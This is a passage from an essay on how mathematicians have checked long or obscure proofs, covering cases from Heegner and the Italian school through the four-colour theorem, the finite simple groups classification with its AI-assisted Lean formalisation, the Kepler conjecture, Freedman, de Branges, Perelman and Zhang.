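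In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 after, and in the Soviet-poor ones it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. The growth in the Soviet-poor subfields suggests how much teams would have grown anyway. After adjusting for subfield and year, the paper estimates that teams grew an extra 8% in the Soviet-rich subfields, roughly a quarter of their total growth. The gap between the groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen, although the change took about eight years to become statistically significant.

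Authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialised. The number of different subject codes they had published in over the previous five years fell by 7% relative to the other group. For the same individuals over time, the fall was only about 1%, so most of the narrowing must have come from a change in who was publishing. This fits Jones's argument that the burden falls on newcomers. Among authors five years into their careers, the relative fall was 6%.

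Competition for jobs from Soviet mathematicians who emigrated could also explain the increase in team sizes. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japan, where few of the emigrants went, and found a similar extra rise of about 7% in team sizes in Japanese journals. This weakens the job-market explanation, but people can publish in a Japanese journal without working in Japan, and Agrawal and colleagues do not rule out a role for the job market. They also warn that people may absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one.

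The main comparison rests on six subfields, so the evidence is thinner than the total of 133,497 papers suggests. When the paper uses the full ranking of all 33 subfields instead of contrasting groups, the effect is still positive but no longer statistically significant. The journal version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), kept the main finding on team size. It seems that new knowledge made some mathematicians specialise and team up, and that this explains a modest part of the trend.

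### How far mathematicians move

Borjas and Doran studied the same event as a shock to the job market. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, emigrated after 1992, and around a third of those settled in the United States. In earlier work, Borjas and Doran had found that American mathematicians became less productive if their research overlapped with the Soviets'. *Cognitive Mobility* examines whether the Americans changed research topics in response.

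After the Soviet Union collapsed, many American mathematicians moved out of the fields that had been most popular there. Borjas and Doran divided 73 fields into the ten most popular in the Soviet Union and the rest. Before the collapse, an American whose first paper was in one of those ten had a 30–35% chance of writing any later paper outside them. By 2005 the chance had risen to about 50%. The most productive mathematicians were less likely to leave, and by one measure those with tenure were too.

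Even the earlier figure is evidence that mathematicians can leave the area they trained in. However, the division between the two groups is crude. The Soviet list includes operator theory but not functional analysis, though a mathematician may need no new training to move between them.

Mathematicians who switched between the two groups of fields took longer to publish. Before the influx, specialists who stayed in their group typically published their next paper within about a year, while those who switched took 2.2 or 2.3 years to publish their first paper in the other group. After the influx, that wait rose to 5.1 years for people leaving the Soviet-style fields and 3.4 years for people entering them. Borjas and Doran suspect the wait grew because many people were trying to move into the same areas at once. These figures cover only moves that led to a publication, so they leave out anyone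 who tried a new subject and gave up before publishing.

The paper also measures the distance between fields by their citations. Let *c*(*f*, *g*) be the share of citations in field *f* that go to field *g*. The distance from *f* to *g* is *c*(*f*, *f*) − *c*(*f*, *g*), divided by the largest value of this difference over all fields *g*. A field is at distance 0 from itself and 1 from the field it cites least. The median distance between two different fields is 0.99, and only 2% of pairs are at 0.75 or less.

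The scale exaggerates how isolated the fields are. If a field gives 60% of its citations to itself and none to the most distant field, another field would have to receive 15% of them to be at a distance of 0.75. Only 40% is left for the other 72 fields, so at most two of them could be that close. A median close to 1 is therefore almost unavoidable when fields mostly cite themselves, as they seem to. But a citation shows which results an author used, and mathematicians can understand many papers they have no reason to cite.

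Agrawal and colleagues found that authors in Soviet-rich subfields narrowed their range, while Borjas and Doran found that the Americans most exposed to the influx broadened theirs. Both findings can be true, since the first study looked at fine subject codes and at everyone outside the Soviet Union, and the second looked at Americans' moves between broad fields. But the burden of knowledge can't fully explain these changes if competition also pushed established mathematicians to learn something new.

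### Heegner's unread proof

A subfield can also lose knowledge it once had. The German mathematician Kurt Heegner encountered this in 1952, when he published a solution to a famous problem of Gauss.

Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail when we allow more numbers. If we include √−5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and it is 1 when factorisation is unique. Gauss conjectured, in slightly different terms, that only nine of the number systems built from the square root of a negative number have class number 1. The last of them comes from √−163. (The list in Caeiro and Darmon has 13 entries because it includes four smaller systems inside those nine.) By 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had shown that there was at most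 one more.

Heegner proved that there isn't one. Caeiro and Darmon explain that he turned each system with class number 1 into a point with whole-number coordinates on a certain curve, so he only had to find all such points. In the main case, this means solving 2*x*(*x*³ + 1) = *y*² in whole numbers. The only solutions have *x* equal to −1, 0, 1 or 2, and they all lead to systems that Gauss already knew.

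Number theorists did not accept the proof. Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner* describes Heegner as a private scholar who worked on electronic engineering as well as mathematics and never held a university post. In a review of the 1952 paper, Patterson adds that Heegner was 58 when it appeared, had lived in considerable poverty after the war, and had recently been seriously ill, probably with a stroke. These circumstances would not have encouraged readers to spend weeks on a difficult paper.

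Readers also had a mathematical reason to doubt Heegner's proof. He relied on an old algebra textbook in which Heinrich Weber had not fully proved some of the statements, so they concluded that his argument had a gap. In 1966 Alan Baker and Harold Stark each solved the problem. Stark and others then went back to Heegner's paper and found that it was essentially right and that the gap was easy to fill. Heegner had died in 1965. The British mathematician Bryan Birch developed Heegner's ideas into what number theorists now call Heegner points, which became an important tool.

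Birch thought that by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. If he was right, even leading number theorists could not appreciate a result in their own subfield, because the subfield had moved on to other methods and they no longer knew part of its literature.

### The Italian school

Unlike Heegner, the Italian algebraic geometers were well respected. Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 1. From about 1885 to 1935 a group centred on Turin and Rome led the subject, and by 1914 two of its members, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques, had sorted all algebraic surfaces into a short list of types.

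They often argued about what happens "in general" and assumed that special cases would not break the argument. Two lines in a plane, for instance, generally meet in one point, but parallel lines don't. An experienced geometer learned to sense when this shortcut was safe. The papers did not state the rules, so a reader from outside the group could not check a proof and had to trust its author. Thurston described the same reliance on shared, unwritten background as normal in a healthy subfield.

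In 1904 Enriques announced a proof of a basic theorem about families of curves on a surface, and Francesco Severi soon published another. In 1921 Severi pointed out that the arguments had gaps, and the two men quarrelled about it for years. The theorem was true, and Poincaré had already proved it in 1910 using analysis.

Some later claims were false. In the 1940s Severi claimed to have proved that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed a degree-six surface with 65. Severi also made a claim about points on surfaces in the 1930s, which David Mumford disproved in 1968.

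Oscar Zariski, who had studied in Rome, tried to write out the Italian school's proofs carefully for a book he published in 1935, but he could not make all of them work. He spent much of his career rebuilding the subject on algebra, and André Weil and later Alexander Grothendieck took the rebuilding much further. Most of the main theorems survived, including the classification of surfaces, so the school's intuition had been good. But nobody could tell the sound results from the unsound ones without redoing the work. Jaffe and Quinn, whose article Thurston was answering, used the episode as a warning about what happens when a community stops insisting on proofs.

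Readers doubted Heegner's correct proof because they did not know the background, while the Italians' readers accepted faulty proofs because they assumed the authors knew it. In both cases, people were judging the author at least as much as the argument, which is hard to avoid when checking would take months. The new foundations made proofs in algebraic geometry much easier to check but made the field harder to enter. Grothendieck's main treatise, which he never finished, runs to about 1,800 pages.

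### Links between distant subfields

Grothendieck's work is also some of the best evidence that the specialties remained connected. In his language, the whole numbers form a kind of geometric object, so number theorists can use theorems about curves and surfaces. In 1967 Robert Langlands wrote to Weil proposing a large network of correspondences between number theory and the study of symmetry. Mathematicians have since proved parts of it, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on one of these correspondences.

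Some connections between fields were a surprise. In 1978 John McKay, who worked on symmetry groups, noticed the number 196,884 in a formula from number theory. The Monster, an enormous group of symmetries, needs a space of at least 196,883 dimensions to act in, one fewer than the number McKay saw. In 1992 Richard Borcherds proved, with help from ideas in string theory, that the formula and the group are connected.

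Some mathematicians still work across subfields. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved in 2004 that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Their proof combined number theory with combinatorics and ideas from ergodic theory, which studies how systems mix over long periods. Tao has also done leading work on partial differential equations.

So mathematicians can move between subfields if they are willing to learn the new one, and the mathematics in the two may turn out to be the same. Yet unification has not made the literature much easier to follow. The Langlands programme connects several subfields, but few mathematicians in any of them can read its papers, and its experts form a subfield of their own. Most mathematicians who move into another subfield do so once or twice in a career, or with a co-author who already works there, whereas an AI model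 has training data from every subfield at once.

Proofs that join distant areas are also hard to referee. An editor may find an expert in each area, but each expert may vouch only for the part they know and trust the other for the rest, leaving nobody well placed to check the step that connects the two parts.

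## 1976 to 2017: proofs too long for one reader

A proof can be too long for referees to check even if they know all the mathematics in it. As a rough rule, a proof was unusually long at 100 pages in 1900, 200 pages in 1950 and 500 pages in 2000. Ruffini's proof had already reached 500 pages two centuries before that.

A paper's page count is a crude measure of how much a reader must understand to check its proof. Pierre Deligne's 1974 paper completing the proof of the Weil conjectures has only about 30 pages, but he estimated that it depended on some 2,000 pages of earlier work. Mathematicians also tend to find shorter versions of long proofs. In 1905, Emanuel Lasker needed 98 pages to prove a theorem in algebra that can now be proved in less than one. But some famous proofs from the last quarter of the twentieth century remained far too long, and mathematicians had to decide whether to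 believe them without reading them through.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough for any map. They followed the same plan as Kempe's failed proof of 1879. If some maps need five colours, there must be a smallest such map, and four colours are enough for any map with fewer countries. Appel and Haken looked for a list of small arrangements of countries, called configurations, that was "unavoidable", meaning that every map contains at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be "reducible", meaning that the smallest map needing five colours cannot contain it. If such a list exists, no map needs five colours.

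Gonthier's *Formal Proof* sets out the counting argument that gives the simplest unavoidable list. We can assume that exactly three borders meet at every corner of the map, because a small extra country can cover any other corner. Let the map have *N* corners, *E* borders and *F* countries, counting the outside as a country. Euler's formula gives *N* − *E* + *F* = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders end at each corner, so 3*N* = 2*E*, and substituting this into Euler's formula gives 2*E* = 6*F* − 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so the average country has 2*E*/*F* = 6 − 12/*F* sides. This is less than 6, so some country has at most five sides.

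To show that a configuration is reducible, one removes it and colours the rest of the map, which is possible because the rest is smaller. The countries around the hole form a ring. In the simplest version of the argument, one then shows that every possible colouring of the ring extends into the hole, if necessary after some of Kempe's swaps. Kempe's argument works for a country with up to four sides but not for one with five, so his successors looked for larger configurations to replace the five-sided country. George Birkhoff found the first in 1913, with a ring of six countries. The number of cases grows quickly with the size of the ring, and a ring of 14 countries has about 20 million.

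The larger configurations also have to form an unavoidable list. Heinrich Heesch published a way to show this in 1969. Each country starts with a score equal to its number of sides, and fractions of a point move between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules. The average score stays below 6, so some country must end up below 6. It is then enough to find a reducible configuration in each of the surroundings that could produce such a country.

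Appel and Haken worked out their list largely by hand and used the university's computers to check that every configuration on it was reducible. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the list had 1,936 configurations at first and later 1,482. Many mathematicians were sceptical, and some asked what would happen if a power surge made the computer skip the one configuration that mattered.

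The part of the proof that didn't use a computer was not much easier to check. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the whole proof in the 1990s, but soon gave up and produced a new proof of the same kind, with 633 configurations. Other mathematicians accepted it immediately, although they couldn't check it by hand either. Gonthier notes that 137 of the 633 configurations have a ring of 14. At one case per second, a person would need about 87 years to check those alone. Thomas later wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

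### Proof or experiment?

In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning that they can look it over, follow it, and be convinced by it alone. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed the machine and its program were reliable, and their evidence for that came from physics, engineering and past performance. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment.

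Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, a genius called Simon, publishes many proofs that everyone can follow, and then starts to justify some steps by saying only that he has verified them. The others come to trust him and write "Simon says" in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" works in much the same way, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

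Some critics replied that his reasoning would make much of ordinary mathematics experimental too. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper also relies on experience to be confident that they copied the digits correctly. The philosopher Paul Teller answered in 1980 that surveying is a way to find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs but do not change the concept of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the debate.

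These replies are convincing about checking. People make mistakes in long calculations more often than computers do, so it would be odd to trust only people. But Tymoczko's "surveyable" also covers understanding, and the replies are less helpful there, since reading that a program has checked 1,482 configurations doesn't teach anyone why four colours are enough.

Gonthier considers rerunning the code weak evidence that the proof is correct, because a program with a mistake in it gives the same wrong answer every time, and programmers make more mistakes than machines do. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the code behind the 633 configurations was correct. He succeeded, but couldn't be sure he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. The only way to settle that was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005 using Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

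Gonthier wrote a checking program inside Coq instead of writing out 20 million cases as lines of proof. He proved once that whenever the program returns "true" for a configuration, the configuration is reducible, so the proof for each configuration consists of running the program. Tymoczko could still object that we trust Coq because of experience. Gonthier more or less agrees, but Coq also checks many other proofs, so users have had far more chances to notice a fault in it than in a program written for one theorem.

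In March 2026 six mathematicians and computer scientists posted another computer proof of the four colour theorem, with 8,202 configurations, the longest list so far. According to Quanta Magazine, it leads to a much faster way of colouring maps, because many of its configurations can be reduced at the same time. The method from the 1997 proof takes about *n*² steps for a map with *n* countries, and the new method takes about *n* log *n*. For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, still wants a proof without a computer and says he will never stop thinking about it.

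### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians wrote nearly all of the longest proof of the twentieth century by hand, and an expert could read any one part of it. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), a history of the project in EMS Magazine, therefore distinguishes two ways a proof can be unsurveyable. Its details may be inside a computer calculation where readers can't see them, or readers may be able to inspect each piece, but the whole is spread over so many papers that nobody can take it in.

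A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the collection, and every transformation can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Many finite groups break down into smaller ones, much as whole numbers factor into primes. Mathematicians call a group "simple" if it does not break down this way. The five rotations of a regular pentagon form a simple group, and so do the 60 rotations of an icosahedron.

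The classification theorem lists all of them. Every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, like the rotations of the pentagon;
- an alternating group, which consists of half the rearrangements of five or more objects (the icosahedron's group is the case of five);
- a group of Lie type, which belongs to one of several infinite series that mostly come from matrices;
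- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that fit into no series, the largest of which is the Monster, with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The proof starts from the assumption that the list is incomplete, which means there is a smallest missing group. Any simple group inside it is smaller and so already on the list, which restricts what the missing group can look like. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson showed, in a 255-page paper, that every simple group outside the cyclic family contains an involution, a transformation such as a half-turn that undoes itself when repeated. Richard Brauer and Kenneth Fowler had already shown that knowing which members of a simple group commute with an involution leaves only finitely many possible groups. Mathematicians could therefore work through the possibilities one type at a time.

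The classification of finite simple groups had to cover a great many types of group. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a programme that divided the remaining work into cases and noted which of them existing papers covered. People who were there told Remmert and Waldecker that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic. Four years later one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote in a letter that he felt the outcome was settled, and around 1980 the community agreed that the theorem was proved. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, recalls that Gorenstein called the effort the "Thirty Years War". The proof filled between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 people.

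When Gorenstein announced the result in 1983, the major case of the quasithin groups, which are small by a certain technical measure, was still open. A partial treatment existed but was unpublished, and experts later realised that finishing it would take deep and difficult work. Mathematicians had been citing the theorem for two decades by the time Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, with 1,221 pages.

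Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile begun to rewrite the whole proof in one place. The first volume of *The classification of the finite simple groups* (Gorenstein, Lyons and colleagues, 1994) appeared two years after Gorenstein's death, and ten of a planned twelve volumes had been published by 2023. *Pure maths in crisis?* (Freiberger, 2019) reports on a talk in which Buzzard used the classification as a warning. Freiberger writes that very few people had probably ever understood the complete proof, and that they were getting older. She adds that someone could in principle piece it together from the literature, but it was not clear who would have the time.

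Formalising the proof looked even less realistic. In November 2024 a contributor to a Lean forum wrote that getting humans to do it would be hopeless, but that it should become a standard challenge for AI (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). By September 2026 a team at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise four of the main theorems in about 994,000 lines of code. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, quotes a team member as saying that the full classification was still a very long way off.

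Less than two months later, on 26 October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Over 24 days, mathematicians and engineers at Axiom, an AI company, had directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal version follows the original proof, not the rewritten one. A person still has to check that Lean has proved the right statement. This takes more effort than the theorem's short list of groups suggests because, as Aschbacher once pointed out, many of those groups are hard to define.

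The agents also found mistakes. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 34 major logical discrepancies. The most serious was in John Walter's 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result the classification depends on. Walter had relied on a false claim, to which PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements, is a counterexample. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon on a repair that uses ideas Solomon published in 1976.

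Group theorists had been right for more than forty years that the classification theorem was true, but they were wrong to think they had a complete proof. The proof for quasithin groups was incomplete until 2004, and Walter's mistake remained after that. Mathematicians who cited the classification could check that the theorem covered what they needed, but most would have had to spend years studying the proof to find these problems.

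### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that the densest way to pack equal balls is to stack them in a pyramid, as grocers stack oranges. This packing fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They reduced the infinitely many possible packings to about 5,000 arrangements of balls around a central one, and used computers to show that none of these could lead to a denser packing.

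Much of the computer's work was proving inequalities by interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the function *x* − arctan *x*, where *x* is between 1 and 2. Suppose we want to show that the function is always positive over that range. Arctan *x* lies between 0.785 and 1.108, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.108 = −0.108, which is too low a bound to show this. If we cut the range in half, the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 for *x* between 1 and 1.5, and at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392 for *x* between 1.5 and 2, so two short calculations cover infinitely many values of *x*. The inequalities in Hales's proof have up to six variables, and cutting alone would produce far too many pieces, so he and Ferguson used more efficient estimates.

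Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked twelve people to referee the proof, when most journals use one to three. Gábor Fejes Tóth led the group from Budapest. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the main part of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. The code, with its inputs and outputs, took up three gigabytes, so the referees could not read all of it. Instead, they studied the logic behind the programs and ran consistency checks. The manuscript made refereeing harder, because Hales and Ferguson had written it as separate papers as the work went along, with slightly different notation in each.

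In 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct. They had found no errors but could not certify it, and MacPherson told Hales they never would, because they had "run out of energy". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it.

The 99% figure was a judgement rather than a calculation. It turned out to be about right for the theorem but too high for the proof as written, because Hales and his collaborators later found and corrected an error in the main estimate, the most difficult part of the original text.

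Hales was frustrated by the delay, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, estimates that it took 20 years of work in total. He started by revising the written argument, which grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space into cells, which made the text much shorter but required longer computer calculations. A large international team finished the formal proof in 2014 and published it in a journal in 2017. It has about half a million lines, and the inequalities alone took around 5,000 hours of processor time.

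Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way, but they say they cannot vouch for the 1998 proof because they formalised a different version. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle for the list of possible counterexamples. Someone translated the statement about this list from Isabelle to HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes the translated statement. Hales acknowledges that this is the weakest link in the formal proof. A reader who wants to be sure of the Kepler conjecture still has to compare the two statements, but this is a far smaller job than the one that exhausted twelve referees.

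### Freedman's disc theorem

Michael Freedman's 1982 paper has fewer than 100 pages, but almost no readers could follow it because he left out most of the explanation.

Freedman proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is roughly that any four-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere can be deformed into one. He needed a way to pull surfaces apart. In a simpler case of the same idea, two curves in a plane cross twice, once going up and once going down. They enclose a disc between the crossings, and sliding one curve across the disc separates them. In four dimensions the disc may cross itself, which blocks the slide. Andrew Casson had suggested using another disc to remove that crossing, but the new disc may cross itself too, so the construction goes on forever. Freedman showed that the resulting infinite tower is topologically equivalent to an ordinary disc,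 so the slide is possible.

Freedman presented the proof at a conference in San Diego in August 1981. Robert Edwards, an expert on the techniques Freedman used, told Kirby, a topologist who was also there, that everyone found the talks incomprehensible and thought the ideas were crazy. A few people met over lunch to work through the argument with Freedman, and Edwards continued at home. By Sunday night he had supplied the last step. He recalls that for about twelve hours nobody else in the world, not even Freedman, understood every detail.

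A journal then asked Edwards to referee the paper. He was writing at least a page of notes for each page of the manuscript, and the journal's secretary rang every week. After about four weeks he told her that the paper was correct but that he could not produce a proper report any time soon. The journal published the paper as it was, and Freedman won a Fields Medal in 1986.

Edwards was right about the theorem, but his notes were not in the paper. Quanta Magazine's *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (2021) describes what followed. People could learn the proof from Freedman or from someone he had taught, but not from the published version, and Freedman's 1990 book with Frank Quinn was hardly easier. Many topologists used the theorem to prove other results without understanding its proof. Fewer young mathematicians entered the area because, as Freedman said, it isn't satisfying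 to work where you don't understand the fundamental theorem. Eventually nobody under 40 knew the proof, and some mathematicians had begun to doubt it.

Peter Teichner, who had learned the proof from Freedman in the early 1990s, asked him to lecture on it again in 2013. Freedman spoke by video to about 50 young mathematicians in Bonn. Some of them turned the lectures into notes, and in 2021, 20 authors published a book of almost 500 pages that fills in the details and corrects a few errors. The book is about five times as long as Freedman's paper, which the journal had wanted Edwards to approve in a few weeks.

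### What mathematicians accepted instead

Teichner told Quanta Magazine that a mathematical result "becomes true" when the experts are convinced. A mathematician writing on the blog of a German research programme, SPP 2026, agreed that mathematics works this way but was bothered by it, because it suggests that non-experts don't matter. For Freedman's theorem, the experts were at first Edwards and a few colleagues he had helped convince. Other topologists accepted their judgment, which was right.

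No small group of experts could have vouched for the whole classification in this way. Group theorists trusted each paper's authors and referees for its contents, and Gorenstein for the claim that the papers together covered every case. Remmert and Waldecker report that people called him the project's CEO, godfather and architect. Alperin called him the "chief optimist". His map of the proof let group theorists divide up the work, but a missing case was also most likely to go unnoticed if he was too optimistic.

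With the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, mathematicians came to accept evidence about how a proof was checked. When the *Annals* published Hales's proof, its editors adopted a policy that referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, but would examine how the authors had tried to prevent errors. This did not satisfy Deligne, who said at the time that he believed in a proof if he understood it. A formal proof would not have satisfied him either. But the formal proofs of both results removed the need to trust the authors' programs, and anyone with enough computer time can repeat the check without help from Hales or Gonthier.

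Mathematicians can trust experts to explain or repair a proof only while those experts are available. Freedman was 62 when he gave his lectures to the group in Bonn. Lyons, born in 1945, and Solomon, born in 1948, were still available to help repair Walter's argument when Axiom's agents found a hole in it in 2026.

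## 1984 to 2026: disputed proofs that few experts could read

Topologists who could not read Freedman's paper could rely on Edwards, who had worked through it. When an author announces a proof of a famous result using a method that no other specialist uses, there may be no one else who has worked through it. Mathematicians then have to decide whether to take months to learn the method before they know if it works. They soon began studying the proofs that Louis de Branges announced in 1984, Grigori Perelman in 2002 and Yitang Zhang in 2013. But they never accepted de Branges's later work on the Riemann hypothesis, and they have argued about Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture since 2012.

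### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

In 1916 the German mathematician Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that if a function of the form *f*(*z*) = *z* + *a*₂*z*² + *a*₃*z*³ + … on the unit disc never takes the same value twice, then the absolute value of each coefficient *aₙ* is at most *n*. The unit disc is the set of complex numbers with absolute value less than 1. For example, *z* + 3*z*² has *a*₂ = 3, which is above the limit of 2, and it equals 0 at both *z* = 0 and *z* = −1/3. By 1972 mathematicians had proved the conjecture for the coefficients up to *a*₆.

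In early 1984 de Branges, of Purdue University, sent a proof of the whole conjecture to about a dozen colleagues. It came at the end of a 385-page typescript for a book on functional analysis, a subject that many experts on the conjecture did not use. De Branges had done respected work, but he had also announced proofs that turned out to be wrong, including one of another famous problem in 1964, so few people were keen to check such a long typescript.

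The proof built on a 1923 method in which Charles Loewner connected the function to a simpler one by a continuous deformation. De Branges calculated a number from the coefficients at each moment of the deformation and showed that this number never went down. It ended at zero, so it could not have been positive at the start, and the bound on the coefficients followed.

De Branges's argument worked only if certain sums of polynomials were never negative. He asked Walter Gautschi, a numerical analyst at Purdue, to check this on a computer. Gautschi found that the condition held for roughly the first 30 coefficients, far more than the six already known. He telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such polynomials, who recognised the inequality as one he and George Gasper had published in 1976.

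De Branges spent part of that spring in Leningrad, where a seminar at the Steklov Institute worked through the proof with him. One member, Isaak Milin, had made a conjecture in 1971 that implied Bieberbach's, and this was the conjecture de Branges had proved. The seminar confirmed the argument and helped him rewrite it without most of the functional analysis. Other specialists could follow this version and accepted the theorem within months, and the 16-page paper appeared in 1985.

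De Branges later applied his theory of spaces of functions to the Riemann hypothesis. His earlier approach would have proved the hypothesis if certain quantities were always positive. Around 1998, Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li, a former student of de Branges, showed that this positivity condition fails for the function in the Riemann hypothesis. De Branges changed the approach and announced a proof in 2004, followed by several revised manuscripts. No group of specialists seems to have worked through them as the Leningrad seminar had worked through his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, and mathematicians continued to treat the hypothesis as open until 2026.

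De Branges's reputation was already poor in 1984, so it does not explain why mathematicians accepted his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture but not his work on the Riemann hypothesis. The difference was that Gautschi could test the main inequality of the Bieberbach proof in a few days, and it held in his tests. Conrey and Li, however, found that a condition needed for the early Riemann work failed.

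### Perelman's early theorem

According to the Poincaré conjecture of 1904, a three-dimensional space can be stretched into a sphere if it is finite and has no edge, and if every loop in it shrinks to a point. Perelman posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003. They total 68 pages and prove both this conjecture and a much more general one by Thurston. Perelman was a respected geometer in St Petersburg who had solved a well-known problem in four pages in 1994. He never submitted the new papers to a journal.

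Perelman was completing a programme that the American mathematician Richard Hamilton had begun in 1982. Hamilton used a process called Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a space much as the flow of heat evens out temperature. A dented ball becomes round, but a space shaped like a dumbbell may pinch at the neck. One then has to cut the neck, cap both ends and restart the flow. To do this safely, Hamilton needed to know every shape that could form near a pinch.

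One shape he had been unable to rule out was built from the "cigar", a surface that is round at one end and approaches a cylinder at the other. Perelman ruled it out in his first paper by proving that if the curvature in a ball of radius *r* is at most 1/*r*², the ball's volume is at least a fixed multiple of *r*³, where the multiple depends on the starting space and how long the flow has run. The three-dimensional cigar shape is nearly flat far from its tip, but a large ball there wraps around the cylinder, so its volume grows only like *r*². For large *r* this is too small, so the shape cannot occur.

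The proof of Perelman's no local collapsing theorem takes only a few pages, and specialists could check it long before they understood the rest of his argument. The theorem ruled out the cigar, a possible model for singularities in Ricci flow that they had been unable to exclude for years, so they had good reason to keep reading. Perelman also lectured in the United States in April 2003 and answered questions at length.

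Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the full argument, in accounts of about 200 to 500 pages: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but all of them could be fixed with his own methods. Experts agreed that the proof was correct by August 2006, when Perelman declined a Fields Medal. Reaching that agreement took nearly four years, but after the first months few experts thought they were wasting their time.

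### Zhang's five weeks

Zhang's case went much faster, although he was little known. He was in his late fifties, taught at the University of New Hampshire and had published very little. On 17 April 2013 he submitted a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* proving that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The gaps between primes grow on average, and nobody had previously proved that infinitely many pairs stay within any fixed distance of each other. The *Annals* accepted the paper about five weeks later.

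Specialists already knew from 2005 work by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım that bounded gaps would follow from a slightly better theorem about how evenly the primes are spread. For example, about a quarter of primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, which is evenness for the divisor 10. For primes up to *x*, an earlier theorem guarantees evenness on average for divisors up to about *x*^(1/2). The 2005 method needed a larger exponent, and any increase would be enough.

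Zhang reached 1/2 + 1/584 by considering only divisors without large prime factors. If *x* is a million, this raises the limit from 1,000 to about 1,024, a tiny improvement but enough. He used techniques that experts on the primes had developed in the 1980s. Two of those experts, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec, were among the referees and could turn directly to the places where earlier attempts had failed. Within a few months, an online collaboration organised by Tao had simplified the argument and reduced 70 million to 4,680. In November 2013, James Maynard found a different method that gave 600.

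Like Heegner, Zhang was an outsider with a correct proof. But his readers still knew the methods he relied on.

### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. *R* is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *R* = 30 and *c* is about *R*^1.43. They conjectured that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have *c* greater than *R* to that power.

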